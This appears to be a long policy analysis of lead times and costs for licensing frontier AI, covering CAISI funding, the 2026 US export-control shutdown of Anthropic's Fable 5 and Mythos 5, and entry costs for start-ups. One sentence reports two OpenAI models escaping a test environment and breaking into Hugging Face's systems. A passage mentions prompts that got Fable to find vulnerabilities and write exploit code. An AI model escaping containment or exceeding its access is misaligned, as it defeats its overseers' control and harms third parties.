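Money would help CAISI more than anything else. IFP estimates that a basic version of the centre would cost $26 million a year, and one that carried out all its tasks under the administration's AI plan $84 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors the bill to put CAISI into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million (FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). The president requested $27 million for the 2027 fiscal year.

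Appropriating the money takes time too. IFP points out that officials prepared the 2027 budget request before Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, two models that were much better at cyberattacks than their predecessors. Unless Congress adds money on its own initiative, the first regular budget to reflect those models will be fiscal 2028's, which starts in October 2027, about a year and a half after they appeared. At least part of this delay is a choice, because the administration could move faster by shifting money within NIST, whose leaders have discretion over roughly 70% of a $1.1 billion research account.

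Pay is harder to fix. IFP based its estimate on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, and private-sector pay packages can be worth many times that. NIST has special authority to pay senior scientists more, and IFP thinks CAISI will have to use it for team leaders.

The British record suggests that the pay gap slows hiring but does not prevent it. The institute recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. The chance to do research on unreleased models, which few other employers can offer, probably helps it recruit. Many jobs at the European office instead involve checking compliance.

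European rules add obstacles that a bigger budget would not remove. Transformer quotes a complaint that the right experts are hard enough to find without requiring them to move to Brussels and hold European citizenship. The jobs advertised this summer come with one-year contracts, renewable up to a total of six years. Winter and Bullock also blame slow procedures and political pressure to balance staff nationalities. They want governments to recruit more experts than current work requires, so that some are available in an emergency.

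For the United States they also suggest a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts the government could call on in an emergency. It would cost little and could save months of recruitment if officials had already arranged security clearances, contracts and practice runs. But the people who best understand a frontier model usually work for its developer, so they would have a conflict of interest in any decision about it, and their employer would need them during the same emergency. Academics and former employees are easier to use, though their knowledge goes out of date. A reserve corps could probably help a regulator interpret test results, but permanent officials would still have to make the decision and defend it in court.

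### Facilities, access and test methods

A government can buy computers and secure rooms fairly quickly, but making an environment safe enough to test the most dangerous capabilities takes longer. Almost three years after it began testing, the AI Security Institute still had work to do on making its testing environment more secure, according to an update it published on 1 October 2026.

Regulators cannot buy access to unreleased models, and only a law can guarantee it. The British obtained access by agreement within months, and the Americans had written agreements about nine months after their institute's launch. But companies can narrow or end such arrangements, and a testing agreement does not oblige them to report everything that goes wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts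 AI models. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

Agreeing on test methods may take longest. A team can write a useful test in weeks, but a regulator that wants to refuse or withdraw a model needs a method that the developer's lawyers cannot easily discredit. In July 2026 the British institute warned that cheap tests can understate the hacking risk a model poses, because models do better when evaluators spend more on computing, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). A developer and a regulator could therefore both test the same model competently and still disagree about whether it crosses a legal line. More funding allows larger tests, but somebody still has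 to decide how much testing is enough. IFP describes some of the work, such as detecting hidden backdoors in models, as an open research problem.

Europe has already had to delay AI rules because it lacked agreed methods. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to write technical standards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The standards were still not ready three years later, so in June 2026 the European Parliament (2026) voted by 423 to 57 to postpone the duties on stand-alone systems until December 2027, sixteen months after they were due to start. Those rules do not cover frontier models as such, but tests for frontier models are newer and change faster, so there is little reason to expect agreement on them sooner.

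### Does crisis speed extend to binding decisions?

Governments can build agencies very fast when they are frightened. Congress created the Transportation Security Administration ten weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and within a year the agency had hired more than 50,000 people and taken over passenger screening at over 400 airports. The price of its main recruitment contract rose from $104 million to more than $700 million. This case and the British institute are evidence that regulators don't always take years to build.

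This is partly because airport screening already existed, so the agency knew what equipment to use and could train recruits in weeks. The British institute had to invent its methods, but it could publish a tentative finding, or privately tell a developer about a problem, without proving anything. If it was wrong, no company lost the right to sell a product. A regulator that can block a model needs published criteria, a procedure for hearing the developer's side, and reasons that will survive an appeal.

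The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took two years to bring its first enforcement action, even though it inherited staff and a body of consumer law from older agencies. President Obama signed the law creating the bureau in July 2010. It opened a year later and announced its first action, against the bank Capital One, in July 2012. It could not use all its powers over firms other than banks until it had a director, in January 2012.

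The Food and Drug Administration took longer over tobacco. A June 2009 law required it to review new tobacco products before sale, and most applicants had to show that theirs was "substantially equivalent" to one already sold in February 2007. The agency announced its first decisions under that test in June 2013, allowing two products and refusing four. Fees from tobacco companies funded the work, so money was probably not the main obstacle. The agency had decades of experience in approving drugs but had never reviewed cigarettes, so it had to work out what equivalence meant in practice, and many applications arrived incomplete. During the wait, companies could keep selling products that they had launched and filed for by March 2011, but later products had to stay off the market until the agency decided.

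Frontier AI looks more like the tobacco case, because officials have no settled test to adopt. But tobacco was not an emergency, and a government alarmed about a particular model would push much harder. A reasonable guess is that a regulator would need two to four years after a law is signed to make a first binding decision that deserves confidence, or possibly closer to one year if the staff and tests already exist.

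### A range for each part

The ranges below are judgements based on a few cases. The low figures apply when there is political urgency, and the high ones apply under ordinary politics without a complete breakdown.

| Part of the lead time | Range | Basis | Can money hurry it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | 3 months to 3½ years | Ten weeks for US aviation security; just over three years from proposal to law for the AI Act | Hardly |
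| Detailed rules | 10 months to 4 years | About ten months to draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models; an average of four years for 16 US rules that the Government Accountability Office studied in 2009 | A little |
| First 40 technical staff | 1 to 2 years | British and European hiring | Yes, if pay and hiring rules allow |
| Secure testing facilities | Under 1 year for basic tests; 3 years or more for the most dangerous | The British institute | Mostly |
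| Access to unreleased models | 6 to 10 months by agreement; as long as the statute takes if compulsory | British and American agreements; the AI Act | No |
| Test methods | 6 to 12 months for useful first tests; 3 years or more for methods that could support a refusal | British testing; the delayed European standards | Partly |

Adding these figures together would overstate the lead time, because a government can recruit, build and negotiate while the legislature debates. But the rules have to wait for the statute, and those two steps alone take from about 13 months to over seven years. Hiring testers early therefore shortens the lead time much less than Winter and Bullock's emphasis on talent implies, unless the legislature also acts early.

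The earlier worked example assumed that building a regulator from scratch takes three years, which is a reasonable middle estimate if the law passes quickly. It also assumed that a regulator could be switched on in three months, which would require finished rules as well as a statute.

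## What happened in 2026 when the capability came before the law?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software that the company would not release it to the public. The United States had no law for deciding who could use such a model. Over the next six months, officials set up a voluntary testing scheme, used export controls to shut down two commercial models, asked a second company to restrict its next release, and signed an accord under which developers check themselves. This episode is the closest there has been to a test of whether licensing institutions must exist before a dangerous capability does.

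| Step | Legal authority | Who decided | Time taken | Way to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos from the public, April | None needed | Anthropic | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Executive order, 2 June | The president's general powers | President Trump | Up to two months after Mythos | None; the order creates no enforceable rights |
| Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Export control law | Commerce Secretary | Three days after release | A licence application or a lawsuit |
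| Limited release of GPT-5.6, 26 June | None cited | White House offices asked; OpenAI agreed | 13 days until public release | No order to challenge |
| Return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 26 June to 1 July | Export control law | Commerce Secretary | 14 to 19 days after the directive | None published |
| Federal testing framework, due 1 August | The June order | Several agencies; the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold | Still unpublished in mid-October | None known |
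| White House accord, 29 September | None; voluntary | The president and six companies | One meeting to sign | Not applicable |

### From Mythos to the June order

The April model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find vulnerabilities (flaws that let an attacker into a system) and write code to exploit them. Anthropic argued that the model was too dangerous for broad release, as Kahn recounts in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), and shared it only with selected partners. No statute required this, so a less cautious developer could have sold the same model.

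Officials first extended the testing agreements they already had with OpenAI and Anthropic. In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examine their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

The White House took longer to agree on an executive order. Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours before, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns (BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026)). He signed a milder version on 2 June. The director of the NSA would use the classified benchmark to decide which models were good enough at hacking to fall under the voluntary testing scheme, and agencies had 60 days to design the rest of the scheme. The order provided no new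 money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part or if the review was too short to find the risks.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), offers developers less protection from licensing than it appears to. The clause disclaiming a mandatory licence does not stop an agency from requiring one under another law, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers. No one can enforce the order in court. The president's disclaimer therefore gave developers no protection when, ten days later, the Commerce Secretary found an existing power to use.

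### Three days from release to shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went on general sale with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block suspicious requests. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the British AI Security Institute and private testers had helped Anthropic's staff attack those safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, and none found a "universal jailbreak", a trick that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

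At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it not to give either model to any foreign national without an individual licence, and threatening criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

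Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence to export something. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis novel and uncertain. One rule that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a limited set of countries, including Russia and China, but his order covered the citizens of every foreign country. It is also unclear whether a company exports anything when its model answers a question. The user never sees the model's weights or code, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls. Commerce might reply that a foreign rival can copy a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers. But engineers can also, with difficulty, recover source code from compiled software, and the department's rule on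 releases to foreigners in the United States does not apply to that software.

The Biden administration had planned a more direct basis, an export category for model weights. Trump's Commerce Department abandoned it in May 2025.

The technical evidence made public was thin. Amazon researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities when given the same problems. Every model Anthropic tried could write the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model. Anthropic wanted to resume selling Fable 5, so its tests were not neutral. But anyone with the Amazon report could repeat them, and officials offered little public evidence to counter them.

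Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was CAISI's job. Two other accounts are hard to reconcile with this. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, wrote in *What Should Be Done*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, that CAISI's staff had reportedly spent much of this period under a stop-work order and could not talk to other agencies. And according to Anthropic, the CAISI researchers who tested Fable's original and later safeguards agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI's findings are an unlikely reason for the shutdown.

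Other explanations circulated. According to an administration account, Anthropic failed to take Amazon's warning seriously. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, lists two more in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*: that Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company access without White House permission, and that the administration was escalating an existing feud. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. Outsiders can't tell how much each of these mattered without the government's internal records.

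Anthropic could have applied for a licence, but there were no published criteria to meet. A lawsuit would also have been difficult, because the export control statute of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. Companies can still bring constitutional claims or argue that an official exceeded the statute. Another company, Legion Legaltech, did sue on 23 June. Four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, including whether his department had skipped the consultation and public notice that the statute requires before it controls an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

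Kessler partly answered them in his testimony. He said the departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review export licence applications, do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. The ban on Fable therefore needed fewer approvals than an exception to it would have.

### A request that was hard to refuse

In late June, when OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to limit the model to a small set of government-approved partners, but they cited no legal authority. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

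OpenAI complied, launching a limited preview on 26 June and telling the government who was taking part. CAISI tested the model, and the company kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-5.6 to the public two days later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the release, but a White House official denied this, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that the timing of a release was entirely up to the company.

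The official was legally right. OpenAI could have released the model to everyone on 26 June, so this was not a licence by the rough test given earlier, which asks whether a developer may proceed after hearing nothing back. But OpenAI had just watched the government take a competitor's main product off the market. Kessler later made the connection himself when a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. He replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the route in the June order.

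That reply is the best evidence that the United States had acquired de facto licensing, in which developers need the government's consent in practice though no statute requires it. The official who held the mandatory power described that power as the penalty for avoiding the voluntary scheme. De facto licensing can also be harder to contest than statutory licensing. OpenAI, for example, had no decision to appeal because officials never issued it an order.

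The delay lasted only 13 days, close to the "couple of weeks" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had predicted to employees. OpenAI nevertheless said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to DW.

### How Anthropic got its models back

Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of organisations and their foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time" and to revise the licence requirement if circumstances changed, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on sale the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

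In the meantime Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often than before. Anthropic says the technique only ever enabled routine defensive work. If so, the shutdown itself did very little for security. The government may have gained more from the promises that came with the settlement. Anthropic agreed to give officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, assign staff to work with them, and provide a large amount of computing power for government testing.

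Those commitments are sensible, and a good regulator might well have asked for them. But Lutnick reached the settlement in private, and in his letter of 26 June he said only that talks had made "significant progress" and that safeguards were now in place. Another developer could not have learned from the letter how to avoid the same treatment or how long it would take to recover.

### The secret framework and the public accord

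The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary scheme. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare, notes that the administration had still not released the result by 13 October. Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. He asks, among other things, which models the framework covers, who is allowed to see it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

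There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, since a published hacking benchmark would help developers train their models to pass it and might give attackers ideas. These reasons don't justify keeping the procedure secret. A new company needs to know whether the scheme applies to it, who decides, and how long a review can last, and none of that would help a hacker. Conner's question about foreign governments matters most to Britain, whose institute tested Fable before launch. The institute has access to models only by agreement, so an American rule against sharing could end much of its most important work.

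On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (A separate order that day made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement by six firms on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories and reports that the White House was considering whether to turn the terms into binding regulation.

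In June the administration decided which organisations could use a particular model, and by the end of September it was relying on company boards. The two policies can coexist because a voluntary accord doesn't reduce the Commerce Department's power, so a developer could meet every commitment in the accord and still receive a letter like the one Anthropic received.

### Ball's diagnosis and his remedy

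Ball published his essay on 26 June, when Fable was still offline. He had argued earlier that month that the executive order would create a compulsory approval regime that was called voluntary, and he now considered himself vindicated. His main complaint was that nobody knew the requirements for approval, including the officials enforcing them. But he called the government's security concerns serious, and blamed some of the president's advisers for playing them down over the previous year.

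Ball also predicted that the government would refuse every company's request to release such a model to the public until a safety standard existed. He was proved wrong within days, when officials let Fable return on 1 July and GPT-5.6 go on general sale on 9 July without a published standard. But his complaint about unknown requirements still held in October.

Ball thought delays would be costly because developers recover much of a frontier model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. Companies have also planned their new data centres around customers worldwide, and might not finish them if the government could cut those customers off. He added that safeguards improve through use, so a model that only a hundred companies can try may stay badly protected for longer. The first two costs depend on how long restrictions last. Companies of this size can tolerate losing two or three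 weeks, but the fear that the next restriction might last six months could do more damage, even if no such restriction ever came.

As a remedy, Ball would have the federal government require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, as California, New York and Illinois do. Independent auditors licensed by the government would check whether companies follow their frameworks, including when they use unreleased models to build better ones. Congress could then make an auditor's certificate compulsory for the largest developers, or reward certified developers with government contracts or protection from some lawsuits.

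He prefers private auditors because they can pay more than the government, buy computing power faster and perhaps win the trust of other countries. He would have them examine the whole company instead of each model, since developers produce many models and may one day update them hourly.

Ball acknowledges an obvious weakness in his plan, which is that auditors would at first hold each company to a standard the company had written. He replies that the leading developers currently know the most about good practice. That is probably true, but he was about to join OpenAI when he wrote this and is affiliated with Fathom, an organisation that promotes the same idea. A compulsory certificate would also in effect be a licence issued by a private body, so Ball's plan is less of an alternative to licensing than it looks. It would change who makes the decision and on what published basis.

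An auditor could have told Lutnick how serious Amazon's discovery was, but that alone would not have prevented the June shutdown. Lutnick would have been free to ignore the advice unless Congress had also limited his export powers.

Froman, writing on the same day as Ball, was more concerned with other countries. Their companies now had to choose between American models they could lose overnight and weaker ones, many of them Chinese. That would undermine Washington's aim of getting allies to build on American technology. Froman also thought it was settled that the government, not the companies, would decide when a model is too dangerous, but less than two weeks later the White House was insisting that release decisions belonged to the companies.

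### Would a standing regulator have done better?

Supporters of early licensing can argue that regulation was harsher because the institutions for it were missing. Lutnick's power concerned foreigners, so he responded to a worry about one flaw in Fable's safeguards with a ban by nationality, which removed the model for everyone. An official with the power to order corrections could have told Anthropic to block Amazon's technique by a certain date and left the rest of the service running. Such an official would also normally have to give reasons. Anthropic received none in writing and had "about 90 minutes' notice", as Ball put it in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

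This is persuasive about the choice of legal power but less so about regulatory capacity, because the government already had some. Its testers had examined Fable's safeguards before the launch and, on Anthropic's account, thought highly of them. Congress had also written a procedure for controlling emerging technologies, which the department may have bypassed. More testers and another statute might not have helped if the people in charge were willing to bypass both. The United States lacked a rule that made officials use the expertise they had and explain themselves to someone who could overrule them. Such a rule might be included in a law with or without licensing.

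Critics of licensing can point out that the government had no licensing agency and still blocked Fable three days after its release. In the earlier worked example, keeping an approval rule permanently in force saved about $100 million a year if officials would otherwise need three months to switch one on. If they need only three days, the saving falls to about $3 million, against an assumed cost of $1 billion.

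But that comparison makes the June directive look better than it was. The worked example assumed a competent decision, whereas officials acted so fast in June partly by skipping steps that a competent decision requires, such as stating a standard and hearing the other side. No court had yet confirmed that the order was lawful. The order also worked only because Fable ran on servers that Anthropic and its partners controlled. If Anthropic had published the model's weights on 9 June, a letter on 12 June would have been useless, and only a rule already in force could have stopped the release.

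The critics' better argument is about how officials used the power. They acted by private letter against a company the president was already fighting, did not publish their evidence, and kept the right to change the terms. Anyone who wants to give the same government broader power to refuse approval has to explain why it would behave differently. Even Anthropic, the company they acted against, said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Sacks, though, has long accused Anthropic of seeking regulation for its own advantage.

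We can only guess how a standing agency would have handled Fable. It might have approved the model based on the testing before launch. In that case, officials would still have had to decide whether to withdraw the model when Amazon's report reached the government after the release, and the approval process would have made little difference. A more cautious agency might have kept Fable off the market for far longer than 19 days. Much would have depended on whether the president could dismiss the agency's leaders.

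The episode is also poor evidence about an idle regime. Officials had to deal with two models of similar power in one month, during very fast progress, while an agency with almost nothing to approve would face quite different pressures.

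## What does an approval regime cost new entrants?

Anthropic carried on after losing Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026, but a start-up waiting for permission to sell its first model might run out of money. Critics of licensing expect it to do most of its economic damage to such start-ups, and expect that damage to be least worthwhile during a plateau.

### How approval makes entry more expensive

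Part of the cost of approval is the same for every applicant. A developer has to run the required tests, secure its computers, write up the results and employ people who can answer the regulator's questions. Most of that work is no smaller for a company with few customers. If it costs $10 million a year, that is 20% of revenue for a developer earning $50 million and 0.1% for one earning $10 billion. The larger company would probably submit more models, but even ten applications at full price would cost it only 1% of revenue.

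Waiting also costs a start-up more, because it may have nothing else to sell in the meantime and its investors expect a higher return. The table adds a six-month delay for two companies that have each spent $200 million on training. All the figures are illustrative.

| | Start-up | Established developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $50m | $10bn |
| Cost of seeking approval | $10m | $10m |
| Return that investors expect | 20% a year | 8% a year |
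| Cost of capital during a six-month delay | $20m | $8m |
| Total as a share of revenue | 60% | 0.18% |

The delay costs the start-up twice as much as the application, not counting lost sales and the salaries of staff with no product to support.

Applicants also risk refusal. If the regulator approves 80% of applications and investors lose everything on the rest, an approved model has to earn 25% more to justify the same investment than if approval were certain (1 divided by 0.8 is 1.25). A company with several models can spread this risk, and one that has applied before can judge it better. Investors in a first-time applicant can do neither, so they will demand a higher return or invest elsewhere.

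Rules can also favour existing firms by assuming that everyone works the way those firms do. American reactor rules were written mainly for reactors cooled by ordinary water, and companies with other designs have had to seek exemptions. An AI regulator might require developers to monitor what users ask a model. A company that runs its model on its own servers could do that, but one that publishes its model's weights could not, however harmless the model. Such rules can arise without regulatory capture, because officials drafting a standard will naturally consult the companies that know current practice best.

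One check on the $10 million figure is CAISI's annual budget, which is the same size and, by IFP's figures, covers about 28 government testers. Official estimates mostly concern much simpler systems. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical "high-risk" system worth €170,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, together adding 5% to 9% to the price. Such systems need far less testing than a frontier model, so these estimates are a poor guide to the cost of a frontier licence.

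### What a plateau would change

In a plateau, slower companies catch up with the leaders, and competition would normally push prices down. An approval regime that keeps some of them out protects the leaders' prices. If customers spend $20 billion a year on frontier models and one more competitor would have cut prices by 5%, its absence costs them $1 billion a year. That equals the entire cost of a live rule in the earlier worked example. (Much of it is money that moves from customers to AI companies' shareholders, so the loss to society as a whole would be smaller.)

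Each review would also achieve less. A regulator that has examined nine models of similar ability has a fair idea of what the tenth can do. It knows less about the tenth developer's safeguards and security, which can be much worse than a competitor's even when the models are equally capable. So a plateau is a reason to shorten and narrow reviews, though not necessarily to stop them.

The main objection to the critics' argument is that approval may add little to the cost of training. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A company that can raise $500 million can probably find another $10 million for approval. This is a good objection while AI is progressing quickly, because the frontier keeps getting more expensive for entrants to reach.

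It gets weaker the longer a plateau lasts, because developers find cheaper ways to reach any given level of ability. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, give an example in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (AI as Normal Technology). The cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. The next table applies the same rate to a frontier model that cost $500 million when the plateau began.

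| Years into the plateau | Cost of training a model to match | $10m approval cost as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500m | 2% |
| 2 | $170m | 6% |
| 5 | $34m | 30% |
| 7 | $11m | 88% |

Image classifiers are a rough guide to language models, so the dates could easily be wrong by several years. The more reliable pattern is that approval would hardly affect who can enter during a short plateau but could become one of the largest remaining barriers during a long one.

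A plateau makes delay less harmful. Ball worried that the June restrictions used up the few months when a model is most profitable. If a model stays competitive for years, a four-month review takes up a much smaller share of the time it can be sold. But a start-up would still have to pay its staff while it waited.

### Airlines, reactors and medical devices

Critics of approval regimes often cite the Civil Aeronautics Board. From 1938 until Congress deregulated the industry in 1978, an airline needed the board's certificate to fly scheduled passengers between American states. Airlines already operating in 1938 got theirs almost automatically. Later applicants had to show that "public convenience and necessity" required another service, and existing airlines could oppose them. Between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to join the major "trunk" airlines,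 and it granted none. It did license smaller carriers for local routes.

The board had no authority over flights within a single state, so fares on those routes can be compared with the fares it controlled. In 1975 the 338-mile flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco could be bought for $18.75, while the 399-mile flight from Boston to Washington, which the board controlled, cost $41.67. Weather and congestion probably explain part of the gap, but safety rules do not, because the California airlines had to meet the same federal standards.

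This is strong evidence against letting a regulator decide whether a market needs another competitor, but weak evidence about an AI safety licence, which would not depend on that judgment. If anything, the California airlines show that strict safety rules and easy entry can coexist. A legislature that wanted to avoid repeating the board's record could bar an AI regulator from considering market demand and deny competitors the right to object to applications.

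American orders for nuclear reactors collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 led to much stricter rules, so the industry's decline can't be blamed on licensing alone. Utilities cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, and after 1978 they ordered no more for about 30 years. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7% a year until 1973 and grew far more slowly afterwards, so utilities no longer needed the plants. High interest rates also made them harder to finance.

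Construction costs were rising at the same time, and regulation was only one of the reasons. In a 2020 article in *Joule*, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues traced over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising workers. Safety rules account for some of that supervision, so the figure does not cleanly separate the effect of regulation from that of poor management.

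In February 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, about four years after the application. The owners finished them in 2024, at more than twice the original cost estimate. The commission also licensed two reactors in South Carolina in 2012, but their owners abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Between 2015 and 2018 it licensed reactors at six more sites, and the companies shelved all of them, largely because natural gas was cheap. Regulation made these projects more expensive, but none was stopped for lack of a licence.

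Applying for approval can be a huge expense for a new company. NuScale, which designs small nuclear reactors, says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing its first design for certification. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission certified the design in January 2023, about six years after NuScale applied. NuScale and its first customers still cancelled their project that November, because too few local utilities wanted power at the rising price.

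A four-year review is a nuisance for a reactor, which takes many years to build anyway, but it would make almost any AI model worthless. On the other hand, an AI developer does not have to win acceptance in a local electricity market before it can sell.

The closest parallel is probably the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island. Its owner spent more than $5 billion on the reactor, then abandoned it in 1989 without selling its power commercially, after years of dispute over evacuation plans. An AI developer that trains a model and only then applies to release it takes a similar risk. Also in 1989, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission created a combined licence to build and operate a reactor, which lets a company settle most disputes before it spends the money. An AI regulator could likewise agree the release tests with a developer before training starts.

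Medical devices resemble AI more closely, because small companies develop many of them and new versions appear often. Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first company to bring a new kind of high-risk device to market spent 34% longer in FDA review than those that followed, a difference of 7.2 months. That implies about 28 months for the pioneer and 21 for a follower. By a rough calculation, the extra wait added at least 7% to the total cost of bringing such a device to market. *Counting the costs and opportunities of medical tech regulation*, from the Smith School of Business, says that Stern drew on 30 years of data and that drug makers, by contrast, do gain from going first.

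The extra time pioneers faced had little to do with how novel the technology was. Stern found that approvals went faster once the FDA had published objective guidelines for a type of device, which suggests that pioneers waited longer partly because officials were still working out what to ask. Small firms were also less likely to be pioneers.

An approval regime could favour new AI companies. The first developer to reach a new level of ability is usually one of the leaders, and it would bear the burden of teaching the regulator. Start-ups that arrived a year later would find the regulator's questions already settled. But the answers might not fit a small company's model if it used an unusual training method or architecture.

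*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2023) compares types of medical device for which the FDA relaxed its rules with types for which it did not. Where the rules were relaxed, companies produced more new technology of higher quality, and the increase was especially large among small and inexperienced firms. Rogers found no measurable rise in serious injuries or deaths from defective devices. This is fairly direct evidence that approval holds back entrants, but the FDA presumably chose to deregulate devices it already understood. The result therefore applies best to AI models that resemble ones a regulator has seen many times, as they would in a plateau.

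Testing can also help an unknown company. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* uses differences between American and European medical device rules to estimate how much testing is best. It concludes that without information from regulatory testing, the market would shut down because buyers would fear getting a bad product. It also finds that American requirements are close to the best level and that Europe could gain 20% in economic surplus by testing more before sale. A bank may likewise hesitate to buy from an unknown AI start-up, and a certificate from a respected tester would reassure it. But buyers of AI can try a model themselves at little cost, which patients can't do with an implant, and a voluntary certificate might reassure the bank just as well as a compulsory one.

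### China's filing system

China has had a working approval regime for AI since August 2023. Before offering a generative AI service with "public opinion properties" to the public, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm. In practice officials apply this to nearly all public chatbots and image generators. A pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, pieced together how the process worked in 2024 from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers:

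1. The company registers its algorithm online, which is largely a formality.
2. For a public-facing model, it also submits a security self-assessment, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It gives the provincial internet regulator accounts for testing the model before launch.
4. If officials dislike how the model behaves, the company adjusts it and they test it again.

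A company cannot formally fail, but it can repeat this loop for a long time. Bit Wise reports that scholars disagreed about whether to call this registration or licensing. By the rough test used earlier, it is licensing, because a company that hears nothing back cannot launch. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, also describe it as approval before entering the market.

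The number of approved services rose from 64 at the end of 2023 to 302 a year later, as Cui (2025) reported in China Daily, and to 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). It had reached 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications had gone through a lighter registration with local offices, which is open to products that simply call a model the regulator has already approved.

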